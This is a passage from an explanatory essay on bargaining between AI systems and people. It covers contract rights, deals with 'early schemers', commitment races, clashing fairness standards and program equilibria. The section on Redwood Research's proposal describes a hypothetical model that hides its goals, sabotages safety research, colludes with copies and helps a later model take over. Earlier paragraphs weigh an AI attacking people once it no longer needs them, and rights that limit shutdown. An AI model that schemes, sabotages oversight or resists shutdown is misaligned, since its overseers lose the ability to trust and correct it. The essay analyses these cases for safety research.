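Enforceable contracts are meant to make peace more profitable. They would let people and AI systems make many small trades, and either side would lose the gains from these trades if it attacked. Suppose an attack would win either side assets worth 60, while peace would let them trade for ten years at a gain of 10 a year each. An attacker would gain 60 and lose 100. The gunslinger problem does not arise here, because an attacker loses the trade even if its victim can't retaliate.

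But the calculation changes if AI systems keep improving. If an AI system expects to need nothing from people after three years, trade is worth only 30 to it, so it does better by attacking. People who foresee this have the same reason A had to strike early. Contract rights therefore look most useful while each side still needs the other, and they do little to prevent an attack when either side expects a large shift in power.

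It is also unclear what would stop a legislature that grants these rights from taking them away. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems have an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computing resources they need. The paper also raises the opposite worry, that a superintelligent system might accept this arrangement while it was useful and abandon it later. Part of its answer is that AI systems would need protection from one another. That gives them a reason to want some legal order, but not necessarily one that protects people.

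Another objection is that rights for AI systems would outlaw the off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law routinely balances rights against each other, and that existing rules on due process would allow an off-switch. The paper accepts that shutting down a system without rights takes less paperwork, but argues that an advanced system may be less willing to cooperate with people who can delete it whenever they like.

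### Paying an AI system to reveal that it is misaligned

Contract rights for AI systems would require new law. In 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* set out deals that an AI company could offer without waiting for that law. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. A "schemer" here is a model that hides its real goals and acts strategically to advance them.

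The essay imagines such a model in March 2028. It would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its work and quietly sabotages safety research when it can. In December the company deploys a more capable model, also misaligned, which eventually takes over. Redwood Research thinks a deal with the first model could have prevented the takeover.

The company would donate money to a foundation that acts on the model's behalf. In return, the model would show that it is misaligned, stop its sabotage, report security holes, contribute research ideas and reveal any signals it uses to collude with copies of itself. The company would learn about the danger before it deployed a stronger model, and it would get better safety research in the meantime.

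The model might accept because its alternatives are poor. Redwood Research focuses on models that have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a model could instead help a later model take over, but the later model may have different goals and no reason to reward it. Suppose the early model values control at 100 and the company's payment at 5. Refusing the deal is worth about 1 to the model, since it has about a 1 percent chance of gaining control. If it believes the company will pay with probability 0.4, the deal is worth 2, and it accepts. If it puts the probability at 0.1, the deal is worth only 0.5, and it refuses. The company could offer more to offset this doubt, but Redwood Research notes that implausibly high offers may be harder to believe.

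The model has good reasons to doubt that the company will pay. Like A in the two-year example, it has something to bargain with now but will have much less once better models have replaced it. It is not a legal person, so it can't sue. By default it will forget the negotiation, while the company will remember anything the model admitted. It may also know that developers often tell models false things, both in ordinary prompts and in safety tests. Two programs might reassure each other by showing their code, but a company has no code that would prove it intends to pay.

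Redwood Research suggests several ways to make the promise more believable:

- Trustees would run the foundation and represent the model's interests. The model would then mainly have to trust them, not the company. The essay admits that binding trustees in this way may be hard, because the law was not designed for it.
- Most of the money would sit in escrow until people had better tools for reading a model's motives. They could then check stored records to see whether it had kept its side of the deal. A model that wanted to use its money soon would gain little from this.
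- Companies would pay at once when a model could show an immediate improvement in its behaviour, which would build a record of kept promises. They would also compensate a model for revealing that it was misaligned.
- Companies would never lie in messages that carry a special marker only they can produce. They could still use fiction in other prompts and tests.

One objection to the honesty rule is that it's unnecessary, because a company that can deceive a model can control it without a deal, and a model that can't be deceived will recognise a real offer. Redwood Research replies that deceiving a model helps only if doing so produces something useful, such as good safety research or a failed takeover attempt that convinces sceptics. If lies only deterred the early model from attempting a takeover, the company could end up less able to control the later one.

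The company also has to be able to trust the model, which can't easily prove that it has stopped its sabotage or given up on taking over. The company can partly avoid this problem by buying things it can check, such as a report of a security hole. For the rest, Redwood Research relies on later investigation and on a model awaiting payment having a stake in people remaining in control. Neither will restrain a model that has a good chance of taking over and always wants more resources, so the deals help only if a weaker schemer appears first. Redwood Research expects this but does not argue for it in the essay.

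A more basic doubt is whether a language model can be a party to a deal at all, since it might agree in one conversation and not know about the agreement in the next. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts, or training the model on documents about it. A model might also ask for a deal because it has read about such offers, even if it has sabotaged nothing and has no help to give. The essay tentatively suggests paying only models that really were scheming and really could help, though the company may not be able to establish this until years later. It also recommends trying such deals on existing models that researchers have trained to underperform on purpose, and keeping any promises made to them.

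## Two agents that lock in incompatible demands

A binding promise would have kept the peace when power was shifting between two parties. But the ability to make binding promises can also cause a bargain to fail, because a party can use it to commit to a demand rather than to an agreement. If both parties do this and their demands add up to more than there is to share, neither can back down.

### Chicken and the demand game

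In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins. If both go straight, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither choice is always best, because a driver should go straight if the other will swerve, and swerve if the other will go straight.

The demand game, which the mathematician John Nash studied in the early 1950s, is a similar problem about dividing a prize. A and B have 100 to share, and each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose each can demand either 40 or 60. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

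| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If A demands 40, it gets 40 whatever B does. If A demands 60, it gets 60 if B demands 40, and nothing otherwise. If A thinks that B will demand 40 with probability *q*, demanding 60 is worth 60*q* to A on average, which is more than 40 when *q* is above 2/3. For example, if A puts *q* at 0.7, demanding 60 is worth 42, so A demands 60. If B believes the same about A, B also demands 60, and both get nothing.

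In this example, neither party has secrets about its strength or values, and both would keep any deal they made. Each gave up a guaranteed 40 for a gamble worth 2 more on average. Letting them demand 50 as well would not remove the problem. If A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that B will ask for 40 and a 10 percent chance that B will ask for 50, demanding 60 is worth 54 to A on average, while demanding 50 is worth 50.

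Clifton calls this miscoordination and treats it as a cause of conflict separate from private information and the inability to commit. Agents that could prove everything about themselves and keep every promise would still sometimes have to commit before they knew what others had committed to.

### From Schelling's bet to commitment races

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a bargainer can gain by giving up some options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more, and shows it to the seller. Any higher price, plus the $5,000, would now cost him more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale,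 the buyer gets his price.

The trick fails if the seller has made a similar bet not to accept less than $18,000. Schelling warned that such tactics risk a stalemate, because one party may commit to terms the other cannot accept.

Vincent Crawford modeled this risk formally in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, two bargainers try to commit themselves to demands, and each learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down. Crawford showed that rational bargainers may both try to commit and then reach an impasse.

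A simpler example shows why they would take the risk. Suppose A and B will split 100 evenly unless one of them commits to a demand. Either can try to commit to demanding 80, and each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. If only one attempt succeeds, the other agent settles for 20. If both succeed, neither gets anything.

If B doesn't try to commit, A expects 65 from trying and 50 from not trying. If B does try, A expects 37.5 from trying and 35 from not trying. A should therefore try in either case, and so should B. When both try, they reach an impasse a quarter of the time, and each expects 37.5 instead of the 50 it would get if neither could commit.

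Better commitment technology can make an impasse more likely. If the chance that an attempted commitment holds rises from 0.5 to 0.59, both agents still do best by attempting one, and the chance of an impasse rises from 25 to about 35 percent. Above 0.6, an agent does better not to try if its opponent is trying, and the game becomes Chicken. Clifton similarly worries that slightly more credible commitments could encourage AI systems to make more threats and so increase the losses from conflict.

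Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considered what happens when each party gains by binding itself before the other does. His argument concerns agents that judge each choice only by its expected consequences. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It will also usually give in to a credible threat, unless it expects this to invite more threats later. So when two of these agents meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage, like a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window while the other driver watches. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the same image to explain commitment mechanisms, which are ways for an agent to bind itself to future actions that others will find credible.

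An agent commits "first" in this sense only if the other agent learns of the commitment before making its own. If A commits at ten o'clock and B commits at noon without having heard about it, A's commitment has no influence on B. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, which can mean committing before it has thought much.

An intelligent agent may see the danger and still commit too early. Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that each agent gains by committing sooner, even though they would all be better off if everyone thought for longer. An AI system might therefore make its most important commitments while it still knows much less than it will later. He imagines two AI systems that reprogram themselves early to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of which demands count as bullying, so when they meet years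 later, they are locked into a war.

People seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo responds that people can rarely bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code to do so. He adds that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people and less worried about their reputations. These arguments are about idealised agents rather than observations of real ones, and he says he is not certain the problem is big.

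### A successor that cannot back down

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes how two AI systems could lock in incompatible demands. Each can build a successor and lock it into demanding 60 percent of some resource, but the other needs time to verify that it has done so. Suppose A locks in its successor on Monday, and B can't confirm this until Friday. If B locks in its own successor on Wednesday, the two successors will demand a total of 120 percent of the resource, and both will be locked in before either system could know that their demands would conflict.

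A could announce its demand on Monday, but B might think A is bluffing. Faster verification would leave less time for both to lock in their demands without knowing the other had done so. But it would also make going first more valuable, because the other side would learn of the commitment in time to give in.

An agent may also choose not to learn what the other has committed to. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), two agents, A and B, prepare to bargain over something like computing power or the values of an AI system they will train together. Beforehand, each can commit itself, spend time preparing, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. If B expects A to see a large demand and give in, B has a reason to make one. A can remove this reason by closing its channel until it has made its own commitment, provided B can tell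 that the channel is closed. But B may do the same, and the two may then commit to incompatible demands.

### A demand that lapses when it clashes

One remedy is to make the demand revocable. B could demand 60 but drop to 40 if it finds that A has also locked in 60. If both agents did this, both would get something.

The problem, DiGiovanni explains, is that an agent has a reason to demand more if it expects the other to back down. If A knows that B will drop to 40, A can lock in 60 without any risk, and B gets 40. Suppose B still thinks there is a 0.7 chance that A would settle for 40 if B's demand were irrevocable. An irrevocable demand for 60 is then worth 42 to B (0.7 × 60), while a revocable one is worth 40, so B has the same reason to gamble as before. If B's rule were to accept whatever A left, A could demand 99.

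In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni (2026) finds the same problem with looking first. Suppose A has registered its bargaining program on a server that both agents trust, and B can read the program before choosing its own. A has a reason to make the program demand more if B has read it, because an agent that looks first probably means to adjust to what it finds. Even if A can't write such a program, it could watch the server and lock in a high demand once B has looked. B avoids a clash by looking, but probably gets a worse deal.

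Whether B takes the gamble depends on its beliefs and on how much it dislikes risk. If B put the chance of A settling at 0.6 instead of 0.7, an irrevocable demand for 60 would be worth only 36, and B would choose the revocable one. DiGiovanni argues that the ability to make conditional commitments does not guarantee that agents will avoid catastrophic conflict. He does not claim that clashes are inevitable, or that it is always rational to risk them. In an earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he expected that smart agents would mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one.

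Other remedies change what happens after agents make incompatible demands. Clifton suggests that agents commit in advance to another round of bargaining if this happens. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies changes to how agents bargain that would leave all of them at least as well off, whatever they had planned to demand.

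### The updateless reply

Some researchers expect highly rational agents to avoid commitment races by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, illustrates this with a bet. Someone who can predict a player's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he gives the player $1,000, but only if he predicts that the player would have paid him $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the $100. Paying now gains the player nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450 on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless player therefore pays, even if it never promised to.

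In the demand game, an updateless A that learns that B has locked in 60 follows the policy that would have been best before it learned this, even if that means refusing the remaining 40. If B would have demanded only 40 from an opponent that never gives in, never giving in was the better policy, and a B that can predict A's refusal has no reason to lock in 60. A does not have to rush to commit, because it can always act later as if it had committed earlier.

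But A's policy works only if B adjusts to it. Suppose A thinks that B will adjust with probability *r* and will otherwise demand 60 regardless. Never giving in is then worth 60*r* to A, while giving in is worth 40, so A will refuse if *r* is above 2/3. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni concludes that two updateless agents, each refusing to let the other's demand affect its own, are basically playing Chicken again. He grants that updatelessness could prevent careless mistakes, such as committing to one way of dividing the prize without having considered another.

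Soto sees a general trade-off in letting an agent's choice depend on what the other agent does. This can avoid a clash, but it also gives the other agent a way to influence the choice. An agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. It has to choose a policy in advance, using beliefs that may be poor, and two agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

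In a comment on Soto's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Learning something could hurt it only if another agent punished it for knowing, and Yudkowsky thinks the other agent should not be able to gain from that punishment.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn whatever they like. But they must still decide whether to let the information change their actions, and he thinks no rule settles this for every set of starting beliefs. Yudkowsky's condition also seems to assume part of what is in dispute. If A demands more because B has looked, A gains if B then gives in. B can prevent this by refusing, but B gets nothing if A has already locked in its demand.

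If the two agents reasoned in exactly the same way, each could count on the other to make the same choice it did. Demanding 60 would then guarantee a clash, so both would demand 40, or 50 if they could. DiGiovanni doubts that AI systems will be so alike. Even if they share a theory of how to make decisions, they may describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have to bargain over high stakes before they have worked out how.

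It is unclear whether training and competition would favour updateless agents. Soto compares them to gamblers who bet everything on their first beliefs, and suspects that more adaptable agents would survive longer. But he notes that the adaptable ones might lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them.

### Does assuming equilibrium hide the problem?

When A and B both demanded 60, each had put a probability of 0.7 on the other demanding 40. Each was mistaken about the other's strategy, which cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium. The game with demands of 40 and 60 has three equilibria, and in none of them are both parties certain to demand 60. In two of them, one party demands 60 and the other demands 40, so nothing is wasted. In the third, each party demands 60 with probability 1/3, and they clash one time in nine.

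DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that research on AI bargaining should stop taking equilibrium for granted. AI systems could choose from a huge range of conditional commitments, so they would probably be unsure which ones their counterparts had made. They might also have a reason to stay unsure, because an agent that learned enough about its counterpart to reach an equilibrium could end up in one where it gets 40 and the other gets 60. DiGiovanni knows of no standard argument for expecting equilibrium that takes this incentive into account.

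He would instead treat another agent's choice as an uncertain fact, like the weather, and ask what an AI system would plausibly believe about it and why. He thinks Bayesian Nash equilibrium would not be enough, because it still assumes that each player knows how the other would act on any given private information.

However, there is a good case for keeping equilibrium analysis, because it allows for bargaining to fail. The one-in-nine clash is an equilibrium result, and so is the failure to trade between a buyer and a seller who hide their values. *Unobserved offers bargaining* gives another example, in which one party makes a demand and the other sees only an imprecise signal of it before accepting or refusing. The responder can't always accept, because the first party would then demand more than the responder was willing to give. So in equilibrium the responder sometimes refuses, even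 though the prize is perfectly divisible and both parties know each other's preferences.

Requiring equilibrium also limits the beliefs a theorist can assume, because it rules out those the agents would abandon if they knew each other's strategies. Without some such limit, a theorist can explain almost any outcome in the demand game by choosing suitable beliefs. For example, the agents clash if both put the probability at 0.7, but settle for 40 each if both put it at 0.6.

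*Critical Comparisons between the Nash Noncooperative Theory and Rationalizability* (Hu and Kaneko, 2012) compares Nash's theory with a weaker standard called rationalizability. Under rationalizability, a demand is reasonable if it is the best reply to at least one thing the other player might reasonably do. Both 40 and 60 meet this standard, so two reasonable players can make incompatible demands. Nash's theory requires a demand to be the best reply to everything the other player might reasonably do. Hu and Kaneko argue that this stricter standard is compatible with each player having free will. That may be a reason to prefer it as a theory of how individuals should decide, but it doesn't show that two AI systems meeting for the first time would satisfy it.

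A more practical defence is that agents can learn what to expect from one another. DiGiovanni cites Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 paper *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. He replies that B's past behaviour may be a poor guide to a new and much more important negotiation, because B may have acted differently when less was at stake and may since have changed its mind about how others reason. He also doesn't think an agent can predict every rational counterpart by asking what it would do itself, because there may be several groups of rational agents that reason in different ways. David Pearce made a related point in 1984, that a player can work out the other's choice by imagining itself in the other's place only if there is a single rational choice.

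The defence from learning looks strongest for software agents that make thousands of similar trades, and weakest for two powerful systems that bargain once over something new to both. The demand game is closer to the second case. DiGiovanni's approach can be used to show how a clash might happen in such a case, but not yet to estimate how likely one is. He accepts that it may offer only rough conclusions about what AI systems would believe.

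## Two agents with different ideas of a fair split

In the demand game, each party asked for 60 because it expected the other to settle for 40. Two parties can also make incompatible demands when each asks only for what it considers fair.

Suppose A and B share 100 hours on a powerful computer. A can use every hour, but B has work for only 40. Each hour a party can use is worth 1 to it, and if they don't agree, neither gets any time. The obvious compromise, an even split, would leave 10 of B's hours idle, and it isn't clear what should replace it.

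### Four rules for dividing the gains

Game theorists have proposed several rules, called bargaining solutions, for choosing one of the efficient deals. The rules below measure each party's gain over the disagreement point, which is zero here.

| Rule | The deal it selects | A's hours | B's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | 60 | 40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained | 71.4 | 28.6 |
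| Egalitarian | The largest gain for whichever party gains less | 60 | 40 |
| Utilitarian | The largest total gain | 60 to 100 | 0 to 40 |

If B gets *x* hours, the Nash product is (100 − *x*) × *x*. This rises until *x* reaches 50, but B has no use for more than 40 hours, so the Nash rule gives B 40. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent about 71.4 percent of its maximum possible gain, which is 100 for A and 40 for B.

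The utilitarian rule does not pick a single split, because every split that gives B 40 hours or fewer has a total value of 100. If an hour were worth slightly more to B than to A, B would get all 40, and if it were worth slightly less, B would get none. The rule therefore depends on comparing A's gains with B's, but utility numbers have no natural common unit. The egalitarian rule also depends on this comparison. If we count B's best outcome as 100 instead of 40, equal gains mean 28.6 hours for B, as under Kalai–Smorodinsky. This rescaling does not change the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky split.

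Suppose A thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky split is fair and B prefers Nash's. A claims 71.4 hours and B claims 40, for a total of 111.4. If both insist, neither gets anything.

Each agent can defend its rule. If B had only 60 hours of work, Nash's rule would still split the time evenly, just as if B could use all 100 hours, while Kalai–Smorodinsky would give B only 37.5. B can fairly object that it shouldn't matter whether it could use more than 60 hours, since it wasn't going to get that many anyway.

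A can reply with a different case. Suppose the best deal available is worth 75 to each party, and either could get 100 if the other got nothing. They then discover a deal worth 100 to A and 70 to B. Under Nash's rule, they switch to the new deal because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so B loses 5 even though the parties' options have improved. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they would draw lots between the new deal and the one that gives B 100 and A nothing, with odds that give each about 77 on average.

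No rule in the table has every property people have wanted in a fair split. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), which studies two agents planning routes through a network, treats fairness as dependent on context and so compares all four rules. Human standards of fairness also vary. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that players in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of *more* than half. Some disliked inequality even in their own favour, or did not want to owe a large gift in return.

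### Agents trained on different standards

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents have different standards of fairness. They describe each standard with a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by how good it is for the parties together. They use "normative disagreement" to mean cases where developers independently train agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

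One of their test games was a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach has the higher total, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to choose between Bach and Stravinsky gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the Nash product. So an agent trained on total welfare may choose Bach every time while an agent trained to avoid inequality chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing.

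In another game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and each could collect certain others alone. Always collecting the shared coins gave the highest total but benefited one agent more. Under a standard that took inequality into account, the other agent could sometimes take a coin for itself.

For comparison, the researchers used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an earlier coin game, each of which has one obvious way to cooperate. They trained some agents to play a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns to maximise a chosen welfare function and punishes an opponent that deviates. The welfare function was either utilitarian or one that penalised inequality. Other agents had no explicit welfare function and learned by taking into account how their opponent was learning.

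In the two comparison games, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. Some agents with no explicit welfare function also failed, because separate training runs had settled on different concerts. In the coin game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook an opponent's attempt at fairness for defection and punished it.

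The agents were small and simple and had no way to discuss their disagreement. The experiment shows how normative disagreement can cause a bargain to fail, but it gives little evidence of how often more capable agents would fail this way. The agents also knew each other's rewards, which removed the private information problem. In the computer example, if A had to rely on B's report of its own workload, B could claim to have work for all 100 hours, and Kalai–Smorodinsky would give B 50 hours instead of 28.6.

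Some bargains avoid normative disagreement. If the parties' positions are identical, every impartial standard recommends treating them alike, by tossing a coin if necessary. Impartial standards also rule out some selfish demands. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, one option gives the first player 15 and the second player 10, while the other gives them 1 and 11. The second player can't defend the second option on any impartial standard, because it has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less.

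### Agents that can switch standards

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. They gave their tit-for-tat agent a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If its opponent seems to be following a different welfare function on the list, the agent picks again. It punishes only behaviour that doesn't fit any of the listed functions.

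If two such agents both accept the utilitarian and the inequality-averse standards, and each picks one at random after a clash, they have a 50% chance of matching on each new try. In the experiments, cooperation improved considerably even when only one agent was adaptive. Coordination failed only when the agents had no acceptable standard in common.

As with a revocable demand, the drawback is that a flexible agent ends up following an inflexible agent's standard. If B accepts either concert and A accepts only Bach, they will go to Bach every time. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between robustness and exploitability as fundamental.

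People may learn to exploit flexible agents too. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people consistently proposed fair trades to one another, although the rules didn't reward fairness. The paper suggests that they might bargain more aggressively if they realised they were facing a language model that readily concedes.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has suggested that AI developers coordinate on the standards their agents will use in bargaining. This would prevent the disagreement between agents, but the developers would first have to agree on a standard, and each might prefer one that favours its own agents. They would probably agree more easily before they knew which standard would favour whom.

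### Newer tests with language models

More recent experiments use language models, which can explain what they want. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared pairs of identical models with mixed pairs. The mixed pairs did better when the negotiators' goals conflicted most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached 79.8 percent joint efficiency, compared with 68.2 and 63.7 percent when each negotiated with a copy of itself. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible, and weaker models began to hold back stronger partners.

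This experiment tested something different from the 2021 one, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Stastny and colleagues deliberately trained agents on conflicting standards of fairness. General-purpose language models may have absorbed similar ideas of fairness from human writing, even when different companies trained them. The newer result is therefore good evidence that separately trained agents can reach agreement, but weaker evidence about agents that disagree about fairness.

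*Sharing the Road* (2026) comes closer to that case by giving language models different objectives. The models bargained over road space for self-driving and human-driven vehicles, with 135 trials for each combination of objectives. Coordination was better with fairness objectives, and it was better when only the self-driving side had one than when only the human-driven side did. But some of the agreements left more of the road unallocated, so two accommodating agents can reach a deal and still miss a better one.

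### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An agent that accepts any offer invites low ones. But if it never takes less than what it considers a fair share, it gets nothing when it meets an agent that sincerely holds a different standard. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a policy between these two, in which an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other party also does worse than it would under the deal the agent considers fair.

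Suppose A and B get 8 each if they don't cooperate. B thinks a fair split is 12 each, while A thinks it should get 13 and B 11. Under Yudkowsky's principle, B refuses A's terms but could accept a deal that gives A 11 and B 10. Both do better than 8, and A gains nothing by asking for more than 12.

The article *ultimatum game*, on the reference site Arbital, describes a later version of the idea, Yudkowsky's suggestion that an agent accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making it. Suppose A proposes to keep 60 out of 100, and B thinks 50 each would be fair. If B accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, A expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so A would do better proposing an even split. At exactly 5/6, A would expect the same from both proposals and have no reason to choose the fair one.

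In general, B divides the share it thinks A deserves by the share A proposes to keep, and accepts with a probability just below the result. If A tried to keep 90, B would accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

The drawback is that some deals fail. With the 60–40 proposal, both agents get nothing about one time in six, and B gets about 33 on average, when it could have had 40 by accepting. But B would get nothing by always refusing, and A might be making an honest mistake about what is fair.

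The same rule helps in the computer example. B thinks A deserves 60 hours and A insists on 71.4, so B accepts just under 84 percent of the time. On average A gets almost 60 hours and B gets about 24, whereas both would get nothing if neither compromised.

In the comments on the 2013 essay, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each party what the *other* thinks it deserves. A would get 60 hours and B 28.6, so only 11.4 would go to waste. But A's opinion would affect only B's share, so A could name a lower figure for B, or threaten to, without losing any hours itself. Yudkowsky's rule wastes more because it leaves a party worse off for making an unreasonable claim. According to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky devised the rule in response to Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always be efficient while giving agents no reason to lie about their preferences.

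### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation assumes that a refusal ends the negotiation. Suppose A can offer an even split after B turns down 60–40, and B then accepts. A now expects 60 × 5/6 + 50 × 1/6, or about 58, so A does better by starting with the unfair offer. In a discussion of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), one reader pointed out that B can't simply refuse all later offers either, because A may have learned something new that makes a better offer possible. B often can't tell such an offer from a bargaining tactic.

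Other agents can also undermine the rule by being more lenient. In the Arbital article's example, responders accept an offer of 30 out of 100 with probability 0.7, so the proposer gets 49 on average. If more than 1 in 14 responders instead accept with probability 0.9, a proposer that can't tell them apart does better by offering everyone 30 than by offering 50. The stricter responders would then have to refuse more often to keep unfair offers unprofitable.

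Samin extends the rule to threats. In his version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 if they crash. The drivers could get 2 each on average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve 97 percent of the time, because a 3 percent chance of a crash is enough to leave the committed driver with less than 2 on average.

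The refusal rate is that low only because a crash would be terrible for the driver who makes the threat. If that driver lost only 1 in a crash, the other would have to refuse about half the time, however badly a crash would hurt it. An agent that followed the rule could then lose a lot against someone with little to lose. The rule also requires knowing the other side's payoffs, and Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about them never to give in to a threat.

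B's refusals discourage unfair demands only if A adjusts to them, as with the updateless policies described earlier. In a commitment race, A may already have locked in its demand. DiGiovanni concludes that proportional refusal solves the bargaining problem only if almost all agents adopt it, or if the others choose their best response to it. Safe Pareto improvements, a remedy discussed later, do not require a shared standard of fairness.

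Samin replies that B should treat a locked-in demand like any other unfair offer, because giving in more readily would encourage agents to lock in their demands. But if the other agent would have made the same demand anyway, B gives up about 7 of the 40 it could have had and gains nothing.

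## Agents that can inspect each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, promises alone did not lead to cooperation. The outcome can change if each player hands its decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Game theorists call this a program game. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

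As before, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) considered a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If B switches to any other program, A's program defects, so B gets at most 1. Neither player wants to switch, even though they play only once and no court enforces an agreement. B can't secure A's cooperation and then defect, because any program that defects against A's must have different code.

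This equilibrium is very fragile, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). Two versions of the program that differ slightly, perhaps only by a blank line, defect against each other. Two companies that had the same idea independently would probably get 1 each.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a more robust program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. FairBot can cooperate with programs whose code looks nothing like its own, and no program can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

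It is harder to see what FairBot does when it meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the reasoning seems to go in a circle. A mathematical result called Löb's theorem breaks the circle. It says that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument, with P as the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

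1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows directly from FairBot's code, so the system can prove it.
2. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
3. FairBot's search finds that proof, so both copies cooperate.

The first step can be proved for this particular P because of FairBot's code. A consistent proof system can't prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" for every P. For a false statement such as 1 = 2, this would amount to the system proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible.

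This argument assumes that FairBot can search for a proof forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch extended it to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Such programs still cooperate with their copies if the limit is high enough.

The outcome depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. By the same reasoning, this program defects against its own copy, although it sounds friendlier than FairBot, because a proof that one copy will defect would cause both to defect. They proved that the length-limited FairBot exploits this program, which settled an open problem.

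### Cooperating by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld (2019) replaced proofs with simulation. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does.

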